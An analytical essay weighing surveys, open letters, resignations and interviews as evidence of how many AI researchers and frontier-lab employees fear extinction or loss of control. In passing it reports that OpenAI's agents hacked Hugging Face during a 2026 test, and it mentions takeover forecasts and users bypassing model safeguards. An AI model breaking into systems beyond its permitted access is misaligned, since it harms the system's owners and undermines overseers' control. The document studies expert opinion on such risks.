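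It is hard to tell which way the absence of company researchers skews the results. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, company researchers more often saw a clear path to automated AI research than academics did. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar doubts in a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to worry about it, but they might also have more faith in their employer's ability to control it. No survey of published authors includes enough company researchers to find out.

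Comparing academics with industry respondents doesn't settle the matter either. In the 2022 data, academics were more likely to put at least a 5% chance on extinction or disempowerment, but industry respondents were more likely to do so when the question named loss of human control as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so a group that is more worried about it should not be less worried overall. The reversal may well be noise, since different people answered the two versions and each group was only a fraction of the 738 respondents.

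For 2023, AI Impacts reports that the median was at least 5% in both industry and academia. Neither group's median was therefore near zero, but the two could still differ modestly. "Industry" in these surveys also covers any company that publishes AI research, so an industry-wide result would not show what Anthropic's pretraining staff think, let alone its sales staff.

### Did the questions invite high answers?

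Critics have objected to the series' wording and its funders. Dietterich told Scientific American that some questions asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that treating researchers as forecasters conceals how uncertain they are and excludes other ways of describing the risk.

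The survey's own results partly test these complaints. The older question about "extremely bad" outcomes asks respondents to assume such machines will exist, while the extinction questions do not. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a smaller share than for any version of the extinction question. Van Erven wanted a mechanism, and when the team supplied one, loss of human control, the median estimate in 2023 was 10%, compared with 5% without it. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so the extra detail presumably made disaster easier to picture.

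The critics are therefore right that wording changes the answers, though not always in the way they suggest. It affects forecasts of dates even more. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a given probability of machines outperforming people at every task, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. In 2024, the forecast was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, a 56-year gap is very hard to defend.

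A more serious challenge is that the size of the estimates may depend on how the question is asked. When other researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X", the answers were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace replies that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated the finding. She also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the others. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts also examined the link between familiarity and alarm.

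Her reply deals well with careless rounding but is less convincing about the format. Neither format is neutral, since an example about lightning may pull people towards tiny numbers and a box that expects a percentage may pull them towards 5 and 10. It seems safest to read the medians as showing that many published researchers don't regard the chance as negligible, and to treat the exact figures as rough.

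The objection about money is that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and Effective Altruism Funds have both supported AI Impacts. Both funders back effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that such work has been easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. She told Scientific American that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction.

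A funder's interests are more likely to affect which questions a survey includes than how thousands of strangers answer them. AI Impacts asks about extinction because it thinks extinction matters, and a group with other interests would have used the space for something else. There is also a survey by people with different interests, which is worth consulting for this reason.

Grace also concedes that she doesn't know what respondents had in mind. Few may have been thinking of extinction, since some mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and the phrase about disempowerment leaves room for those. Definitions matter just as much for "catastrophic" risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave repeated estimates and saw summaries of the group's views between rounds. They put the chance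 of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so an expert who foresaw one very expensive cyberattack could give a high estimate without expecting anyone to die.

### An open question and a very different answer

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team published its first findings as *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

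O'Donovan and colleagues used a much broader sampling frame than AI Impacts did. They collected 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects from the preprint server arXiv, dated between January 2020 and February 2024, and randomly invited 99,516 of the papers' authors. These included scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study the technology. Of those who answered, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The frame therefore probably includes more people who use AI as a tool but don't have it as their main field, although 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

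The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis uses 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those invited. Grace has criticized the low rate and the lack of any reported check for nonresponse bias. She also called the choice of people to invite opaque, but that is hard to maintain now that the 2026 paper describes how the team built the list. Her concern about nonresponse is reasonable, since UCL offered no payment and, without assumptions about how nonrespondents would have answered, the possible range for any result would be more than 95 percentage points wide.

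The team used judgement to sort the 3,718 free-text answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. "Alignment and control", a further 4%, was a separate category from existential risk, although someone who fears losing control of AI may well have extinction in mind. Some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered pandemics. Even if no answer fell into both existential risk and "alignment and control", the two categories would add up to only 7%.

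Karanam, one of the UCL researchers, titled an article on the results *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because the survey asked each person only for their greatest worry. A researcher with serious fears about extinction and slightly greater fears about disinformation would appear only under disinformation.

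A researcher can easily answer both surveys consistently. If she is nearly certain that AI will flood the next election with fake videos and also sees a 10% chance that it will one day permanently disempower humanity, she would tell UCL about the videos and give AI Impacts the 10% estimate.

The 2024 AI Impacts wave suggests that many researchers do think this way. In that survey, 83% of respondents said AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Portfolio reports that the figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. The two surveys broadly agree on which concerns come first, and they differ mainly because UCL recorded only the top of each person's list.

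Some tension remains. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible harm from fake videos. Researchers who give 10% may not weigh risks this way, just as most people don't. They may also think the danger is too distant to worry about now, or they may not be very confident in the number. We can't distinguish between these explanations using UCL's question or AI Impacts' questions.

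The two surveys support different conclusions about how safety teams compare with the wider field. Someone like Hubinger is fairly typical of published researchers in thinking that AI could end in disaster, but quite unusual in focusing his work on that possibility. Some of the public argument about whether lab staff are "out of touch" with the field probably arises because people consider only one of these facts.

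Only 9% of the UCL respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public.

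### The poll of October 2026

Apart from the Delphi study, all the answers above date from 2024 or earlier. AI systems have improved enormously since then, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The only newer figures come from the small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, run online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Besides the 39.2% who wanted frontier development slowed, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, according to Playtech, for a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

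*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That matches the Cybernews total, and Cybernews had also asked about systems that improve themselves. The two reports therefore probably describe the same survey and should not count as independent evidence unless a second pollster is identified.

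Cybernews accepted authors of both preprints and peer-reviewed papers. Playtech's account omits how many people Cybernews invited and how it found them, so the response rate can't be calculated. About 44% of respondents were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, where most of the frontier companies are. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 54.9% figure would be nearly ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

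The field may have changed its mind since December 2024, when 34% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey preferred a slower pace, but comparing that figure with Cybernews's 54.9% isn't enough to show it. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked which global pace would make people most optimistic. The samples also differ, and one is fifteen times the size of the other.

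Among the Cybernews respondents, 37.9% chose misuse by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years, and 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power and economic disruption. Misaligned AI came third with 20.4%. That is far above the 4% for alignment and control in the UCL survey, but the Cybernews respondents chose from broad categories instead of writing their own answers. Nearly two-thirds of them found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

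## What can be learned from open letters signed by company staff?

Surveys of published authors miss most of the people who train frontier models, but open letters reach them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It is the largest public record of what staff at these companies are willing to endorse. Unlike a survey, a letter records only the people who agree with it, so the number of opponents is unknown.

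### What the signers asked for

The signers wrote that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control. They said no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would not slow down too. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

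The signers were not yet asking any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. He said they did not want a pause, but were concerned about how the technology was advancing and wanted to be able to slow it later.

The letter's wording made it easy to sign. The newsletter writer thezvi praised it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* because people could agree with it without believing that the time to slow down had come or endorsing a particular view of the dangers. Nate Soares thought it was "softpedaling" a technology that could destroy civilisation, and would have preferred a sentence about the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi liked that sentence but thought the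 word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. The milder wording raises the number of signatures but makes each one less informative as a measure of opinion.

Seventy signers left public comments, which vary widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that badly designed pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be planned in advance. All four accept that things could go badly enough to justify preparing, but their p(doom) could be anywhere from very low to very high.

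Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter publicly, so it was not a protest against management. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names two non-profits that supported the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

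Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) describes the signers as verified, but the organisers don't appear to have explained how they checked. They did know some signers' real names. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" wrote that he had signed under his own name and that the organisers preferred his pseudonym. They were less strict about employers, since the statement presents its signers as employees of frontier AI companies but one works at EleutherAI, a research group that doesn't compete at the frontier. A few such cases among more than a thousand names hardly affect the totals.

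### The first-day count

At the end of the first day the list had 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. akrolsmir, who saved a copy, counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Anthropic supplied almost half the signatures, although it is smaller than OpenAI and far smaller than Google. thezvi noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

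That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at three companies by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each. thezvi reproduces his results:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

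Trask's numerators are slightly higher than akrolsmir's, perhaps because he counted later. He also searched the web page for each company's name, which picks up mentions in the comments too. Using akrolsmir's numerators would lower Anthropic's share only to 9.6%.

The employee counts used to calculate these shares are a bigger problem. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists a company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who have left without updating their profile. Its figure of 10,473 for OpenAI is probably much too high, since the company hoped to have 8,000 staff by the end of the year. If OpenAI has between 4,500 employees, the number reported in March, and 8,000, Trask's 350 signers would be 4.4% to 7.8% of its staff. Olson counted a little over 11,000 employees at four companies that spring, less than half of what LinkedIn showed for three of them in July. If her total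 is closer to the truth, about one in ten employees signed, rather than one in 25.

For Google, the signer count and the employee count cover different groups. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so the figure of 10,219 can only refer to DeepMind or something close to it. But the 199 signers come from all over Google, including a security chief for media and entertainment clients at Google Cloud, and most of the others list job titles that don't reveal whether they work at DeepMind. If LinkedIn's headcount is right, the share of DeepMind employees who signed is below 1.9%. The share for all of Google is below 0.2%.

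All the denominators also include people in sales, recruiting, law and finance. If these employees were less likely than researchers to sign, the share among technical staff would be higher than Trask's figures. Some did sign, including account executives, recruiters and a lawyer at OpenAI.

### From signatures to opinions

The worst-case bounds on support at Anthropic run from 9.8% to 100%, since nobody knows what the other employees think. To say more, one has to guess how many of the people who agreed with the letter went on to sign it. Suppose that only concerned people sign. Let *c* be the share of a company's staff who are concerned, and *q* the fraction of those who sign. The share of staff who sign is then *c·q*, and

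*c* = share who signed / *q*

If every concerned person at Anthropic signed, *q* is 1 and 9.8% of the staff are concerned. If only a quarter of them signed, *q* is 0.25 and about 39% of the staff are concerned (9.8% / 0.25). The next table uses Trask's shares and several values of *q*.

| Company | All concerned staff sign | Half sign | A quarter sign | A tenth sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 20% | 39% | 98% |
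| OpenAI | 3.3% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 4% | 8% | 19% |

A value of a quarter is easy to reach, because several things must happen before somebody signs. If 80% of concerned employees hear about the letter in time, 60% of those agree with what it requests, and half of those are willing to sign, then *q* is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. (These numbers are invented.)

The number of signatures added after publication is evidence about the first of those steps. Metz and Ghaffary of Bloomberg report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating the petition before it came out. The press coverage that followed must have reached nearly everyone at these companies. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324, only 190 more than on the first day. If many sympathetic employees had not heard of the letter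 in time, the increase should have been larger. But people may also have seen little point in adding their names to a list that already had more than 1,100.

That last possibility matters a lot at Anthropic. Its chief executive and several co-founders signed, and the company endorsed the letter, so an ordinary employee can't have risked much by signing. A sceptic could conclude that nearly everyone who agreed signed, which would put concern at Anthropic not far above 10%. But the endorsement also meant that an engineer's signature added almost nothing to the message, so people who agreed may reasonably not have bothered to sign. Neither argument gives a value for *q*, and the table shows how much depends on it.

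The formula also assumes that nobody signs without being concerned, which may not be true of such mild wording. If unconcerned employees sign at a rate *u*, the share who are concerned becomes

*c* = (share who signed − *u*) / (*q* − *u*)

With *q* at a quarter and *u* at just 1%, the estimate falls from 39% to 37% for Anthropic, from 13% to 10% for OpenAI, and from 8% to 4% for Google. A few casual signers can distort the estimate more when a company's turnout is low.

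### Why Anthropic's turnout was higher

By Trask's figures, Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees and five times as likely as Google employees. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic's staff are more worried. Coxon, who signed this letter, later said much the same when comparing the two companies he had worked for. Hubinger and Marks also signed.

These figures could also arise if staff at all three companies were equally concerned. For example, 39% of staff could be concerned at each company, with 25% of those people signing at Anthropic, 8.5% at OpenAI and 5% at Google. Such differences are plausible, given how differently the companies treated the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI endorsed the text, and its chief scientist signed, but thezvi doesn't list Altman among the signers. Google said only that it was committed to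 developing AI safely and securely, according to Metz and Ghaffary.

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. On the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the discourse of rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta engineers deciding whether to sign therefore had company leaders on opposite sides.

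Because akrolsmir's list shows an employer for each anonymous signer, the anonymous entries give a rough idea of how risky people at each company thought signing would be. There were about 65 at Google, 124 at Anthropic, 58 at OpenAI and 11 at Meta, to within a handful of entries. About a third of Google's signers hid their names, compared with a little under a quarter at Anthropic and less than a fifth at OpenAI. This fits the idea that Google staff felt more exposed. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, where more than a hundred people stayed anonymous on a letter that their own chief executive had signed. Some of them may have been more worried about strangers on the internet than about their employer. The list also leaves out an unknown number of people who thought even an anonymous entry was too risky.

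Some outsiders question the signers' motives. The Next Web reports the charge that large companies use safety letters to keep smaller competitors out, and quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." His point applies much more to the executives who signed, who could change what their companies do, than to a network engineer, who can't slow anything down by herself. The executives also gave up little by signing, since they were asking somebody else to build tools that do not exist yet. For both groups, signing a request this mild is weaker evidence of concern than an act that required sacrifice would be.

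### How many signers work on safety?

If most signers came from safety teams, we could learn little from the letter about everyone else. The public list includes about 40 named signers, just under 5% of the 867, whose titles mention safety, alignment, interpretability, preparedness (OpenAI's and Meta's word for work on severe risks) or something very similar. Borderline titles, such as trust-and-safety analyst or recruiter for safety research, could change the count by about five either way.

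The count is much too low, however, because most signers from Anthropic and OpenAI gave only their employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which covers many kinds of jobs. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, uses that title, as do many safety researchers. Marks, a safety researcher, and Coxon, who worked on pretraining, are both listed only as "Anthropic". Xerxes Dotiwalla is listed as "Google", and he mentions only in his comment that he has devoted his career to the safety and alignment of advanced AI. Just half a dozen of the roughly 400 named signers from Anthropic have a recognisable safety title.

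Meta provides a better sample, since most of its signers described their jobs. Of the 50 or so who gave their names, about 43 listed a specific role, and nine of those, about a fifth, worked in safety. The LessWrong tally had counted only five full-time technical safety staff at Meta in 2025, which supports the readers who thought its figures were too low. If a fifth of all named signers worked on safety, there would be about 180 of them. This is a rough guess, because Meta may be unusual. Safety staff may make up a larger share of signers at a company whose chief executive dislikes talk of doom than at one where signing is normal.

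Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies. If all of them had signed by name, they would make up 43% of the named signers, which is a rough ceiling on the share who work on safety. The share could be higher only if she missed many people and nearly all safety staff signed. The best estimate is about 20%, with a plausible range from 5% to a little over 40%, so most named signers do some other job.

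Worry about automated AI research is not confined to safety teams, since the signatories include other people close to the work the letter is about. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Joseph, whose team trains the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models did more of that work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

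Safety staff were still far more likely to sign than their colleagues. If 180 of them signed by name, that is nearly half of Olson's total for safety staff, compared with only 2% or 3% of other staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These numbers are weak, and the real gap could be several times smaller. But there would still be a gap after any reasonable correction, because safety teams are so small that even 100 signatures would be a large share of them.

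Senior people are probably over-represented too. thezvi thought that the organisers had concentrated on the higher end of the workforce, and that far more than 4% of the best-known employees had signed. This could be because concern rises with seniority, as Marks claims, or, more simply, because organisers approach famous people first to get the letter into the newspapers.

### Three other letters

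Staff at these companies have signed other letters under very different conditions, and the turnout has ranged from almost everyone to almost nobody.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days, by press counts, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and he came back, which he did. Microsoft had offered them jobs, a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company surviving, and colleagues could notice who had not signed, so the letter doesn't show that over 90% of the staff admired Altman's leadership. One of thezvi's readers, comparing it with "Pacing the Frontier", pointed out that the OpenAI letter put pressure on the signers' own bosses, who could give them what they wanted, whereas the 2026 signers were hoping to change a government's policy.

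Staff had incentives not to sign "Right to Warn", the 2024 letter asking for safer ways to raise concerns. It had only 13 signers, some of whom had already left their companies. One of its organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked in OpenAI's governance division. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the group said that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. The small number of signatures is therefore very weak evidence that few people agreed. If one sympathiser in a hundred dared to sign, there were 1,300 sympathisers, and if one in two did, there were 26.

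A small number of signatures also doesn't show that the signers are right. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

The third letter, "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 2026), concerned military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the same permission, and staff at those two companies urged their leaders to refuse too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the signers' view that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Part of the letter's purpose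 was therefore to show employees how many colleagues agreed with them.

Engadget reported that the letter had more than 450 signatures soon after publication, almost 400 from Google employees and the rest from OpenAI employees. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, had verified that all signers were current employees. About half stayed anonymous, twice the proportion on "Pacing the Frontier", as one would expect if people fear consequences more when they criticise a deal their own employer is negotiating. The total later grew to nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

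In February, Google's early signers of the military letter outnumbered OpenAI's by roughly seven to one, but in July OpenAI's signers of "Pacing the Frontier" outnumbered Google's by 330 to 191. Google's low turnout in July can't be explained by a dislike of signing letters, since twice as many of its staff had signed a riskier one five months earlier. They may have cared more about weapons and surveillance than about automated research, or they may have seen "Pacing the Frontier" as a project of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that endorsed it.

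The four letters drew more than 700 OpenAI signatures in 2023, 11 in 2024 (including former staff), more than 50 in the first count of February 2026, and 330 that July. The company grew several times over during that period, and the letters were about different things. Even so, turnout was highest when signing protected people's jobs and shares, and lowest when legal agreements made signing difficult. It was also several times higher when management had endorsed the text than when the signers were challenging a negotiation. Turnout on any one letter therefore depends at least as much on the consequences of signing as on how many people agree.

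## What do resignations, public statements and leaked conversations show?

In September 2026, staff resigned in public and said under their own names that their employers may be building something that could kill everyone. An employee risks more by doing either than by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed, which carries little risk. These statements are therefore better evidence of sincerity than a signature, but much worse evidence of how many people agree, because nobody counted those who kept quiet.

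### Coxon's resignation and the people who backed him

According to Gizmodo, Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model, moved to Anthropic in 2026 and left within months. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

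Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million views two days later. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) records one of the sceptical replies, from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer's remark doesn't weaken Coxon's view of the risk, which rested on three years of training models at two companies, but it does weaken Coxon's comparison of the companies' staff. Coxon had known his OpenAI colleagues for two years or more and his Anthropic colleagues for a few months at most, and he had chosen to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, which may have influenced his opinion of both.

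Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

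These three people agreed less closely than the headlines suggested. Coxon spoke of a risk by the end of the decade, but he said "could" and gave no probability, so his wording would fit a risk of 0.5% as well as one of 40%. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a much longer period. Marks gave neither a number nor a date.

More people spoke under their own names over the next few days. The table draws on Nolan, The Straits Times and Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

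| Person | Employer | Role | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, until 8 September | Pretraining researcher | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Safety: leads alignment science | The chance is above 10% within a decade |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | Safety: leads Cognitive Oversight | AI developers believe AI could cause extinction |
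| Julie Steele | OpenAI | Safety researcher | AI companies need to slow down |
| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI | Chief scientist | No one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence |
| Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | Not given | Worried that AI will kill everyone |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center (also on OpenAI's board) | Safety: heads the centre | There is a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control very soon |

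Three of the five current lab employees in the table work on safety. Pachocki doesn't, but his quotes in the press don't mention extinction. Coxon is the only person in the table, except possibly Kirsch, who had a job outside safety and spoke of everyone dying. The table is surely incomplete, because Ghaffary describes a wave of support from employees at various AI companies, including several of Coxon's former colleagues, without giving their names or jobs. Reporters naturally quoted people whose titles made the story stronger, and a head of alignment science's title does that more than a data pipeline engineer's.

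Christiano's statement is not evidence of what staff at frontier AI companies think, because he heads the Alignment Research Center, which is not a frontier AI company. He led alignment at OpenAI years ago and joined its board the day after Coxon's posts. In November, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not his p(doom), which would also depend on whether such a system turned against people.

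Coxon's job made his resignation unusual, because most of the well-known earlier departures came from people in safety or governance. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left in 2024, as did Daniel Kokotajlo. Mrinank Sharma, whom NDTV calls Anthropic's safety chief, left in 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. Not every such departure was about extinction. Alex Turner quit Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted, in NDTV's phrase, "killer drones".

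### What the New York Times and the BBC heard

The New York Times obtained internal messages from a company chat at Anthropic. One employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that it was good that Coxon had taken "the group chat public." The Times also relied on a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Nine of its sources described staff from several labs gathering to discuss what to do after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Six said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Two had attended a meeting at which Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down if rival labs did too.

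"We've all" can hardly mean the whole company. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees on LinkedIn, and the Times quotes two messages. People who write about a colleague's resignation in a chat are also likely to be those it affected. The article has a dozen sources at four companies and doesn't give their jobs. Some of what they said was second-hand, such as that other people were asking for a pause. But the messages show that some people at Anthropic already talked this way among themselves, when they had less reason to impress outsiders.

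The BBC's interviews suggest the opposite. According to Mesazhi's Albanian account, the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. The account describes three of them. An unnamed former OpenAI employee, who knew Coxon when they both worked there, thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, the Meta data scientist, is the only one of the three described as currently working at a frontier company. Rishub Jain left DeepMind and now runs a safety research company.

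Jain's comments only partly support the sceptics. He explained why people in the industry joked about the warnings, but he also said that experts had more nuanced views and that there were concrete risks to prevent, such as users and hackers getting round a model's safeguards. Excluding him, two identified people plainly doubted the warnings. Mesazhi doesn't identify who replied "Lol" or "Haaaaaa", so those replies may have come from the same two people or from others.

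The alarmed outnumber the others in these accounts by about a dozen to two or three, but that doesn't show they are the majority, because each newsroom was reporting on a particular mood and presumably talked to people who could describe it. Jain and the Anthropic employee who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" do agree that the idea is old and familiar. Far more of the labs' staff may have heard the argument than believe it.

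Jasmine Sun, a journalist, goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences and interviews researchers off the record. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with her, writes that many AI researchers expect mass job losses and that "some" think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone. When Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea, and they doubted that many jobs would be left. Sun's contacts aren't a random sample, but she heard about jobs and extinction from the same circle, so the way she chose people probably affected both answers. The finding that more of them expect mass job losses than see a chance of extinction is therefore more reliable than either estimate alone, though "many" and "some" are both vague.

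### The "From Inside" interviews

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can control the most advanced AI models, interviewed 22 current and former lab employees on record and first published 12 of the interviews on the site From Inside. Those 12 interviewees had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

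Palisade acknowledges that it relied on contacts and that its sample overrepresents safety staff. It also acknowledges, in questions and answers summarised by SMARTmania, that the people who agreed to take part were mainly those with something to say. It says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the published series, is Palisade's executive director. He helped to build Anthropic's information security programme, so he adds a role outside alignment research, but he is hardly independent of the project.

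Each step in making the series probably favoured alarm. Palisade had to know somebody, that person had to be willing to talk on camera, and Palisade had to choose which interviews to publish first. The ten unpublished interviews may be milder, or they may have needed more editing. The series would have looked much the same whether 2% or 50% of lab staff shared Irving's estimate.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people give. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies won't stop just because he goes. Ladish left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, since any of them could stop on its own. Palisade found these people through one network, yet they disagree about whether to stay and what companies should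 do. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* complains that the series describes the danger well but offers no shared solution, which itself suggests that safety researchers don't share one view.

### How much a few voices can prove

One sincere statement is enough to show that a view exists in a group. Coxon's posts show that fear of extinction isn't limited to safety teams, and Fraser's comments show that not everyone at a frontier company shares it. If the speaker's job is known, the statement also shows one part of the company where someone holds the view. Measuring how common the view is requires knowing how the speakers were found.

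The main obstacle to generalizing from these speakers is that they weren't chosen at random. Suppose a pollster picked 12 employees at random and all 12 said that AI might cause human extinction. If 78% of staff would say this, the chance of that result would be 0.78¹², or about 5%, so the pollster could be fairly confident that more than three-quarters of the staff agreed. Now suppose that a reporter asks contacts to suggest worried people at companies with 11,000 employees between them, and that only 1% of those employees are worried. That is still 110 people. A good reporter could find 12 of them in a few days, and the article would read the same as if 90% were worried.

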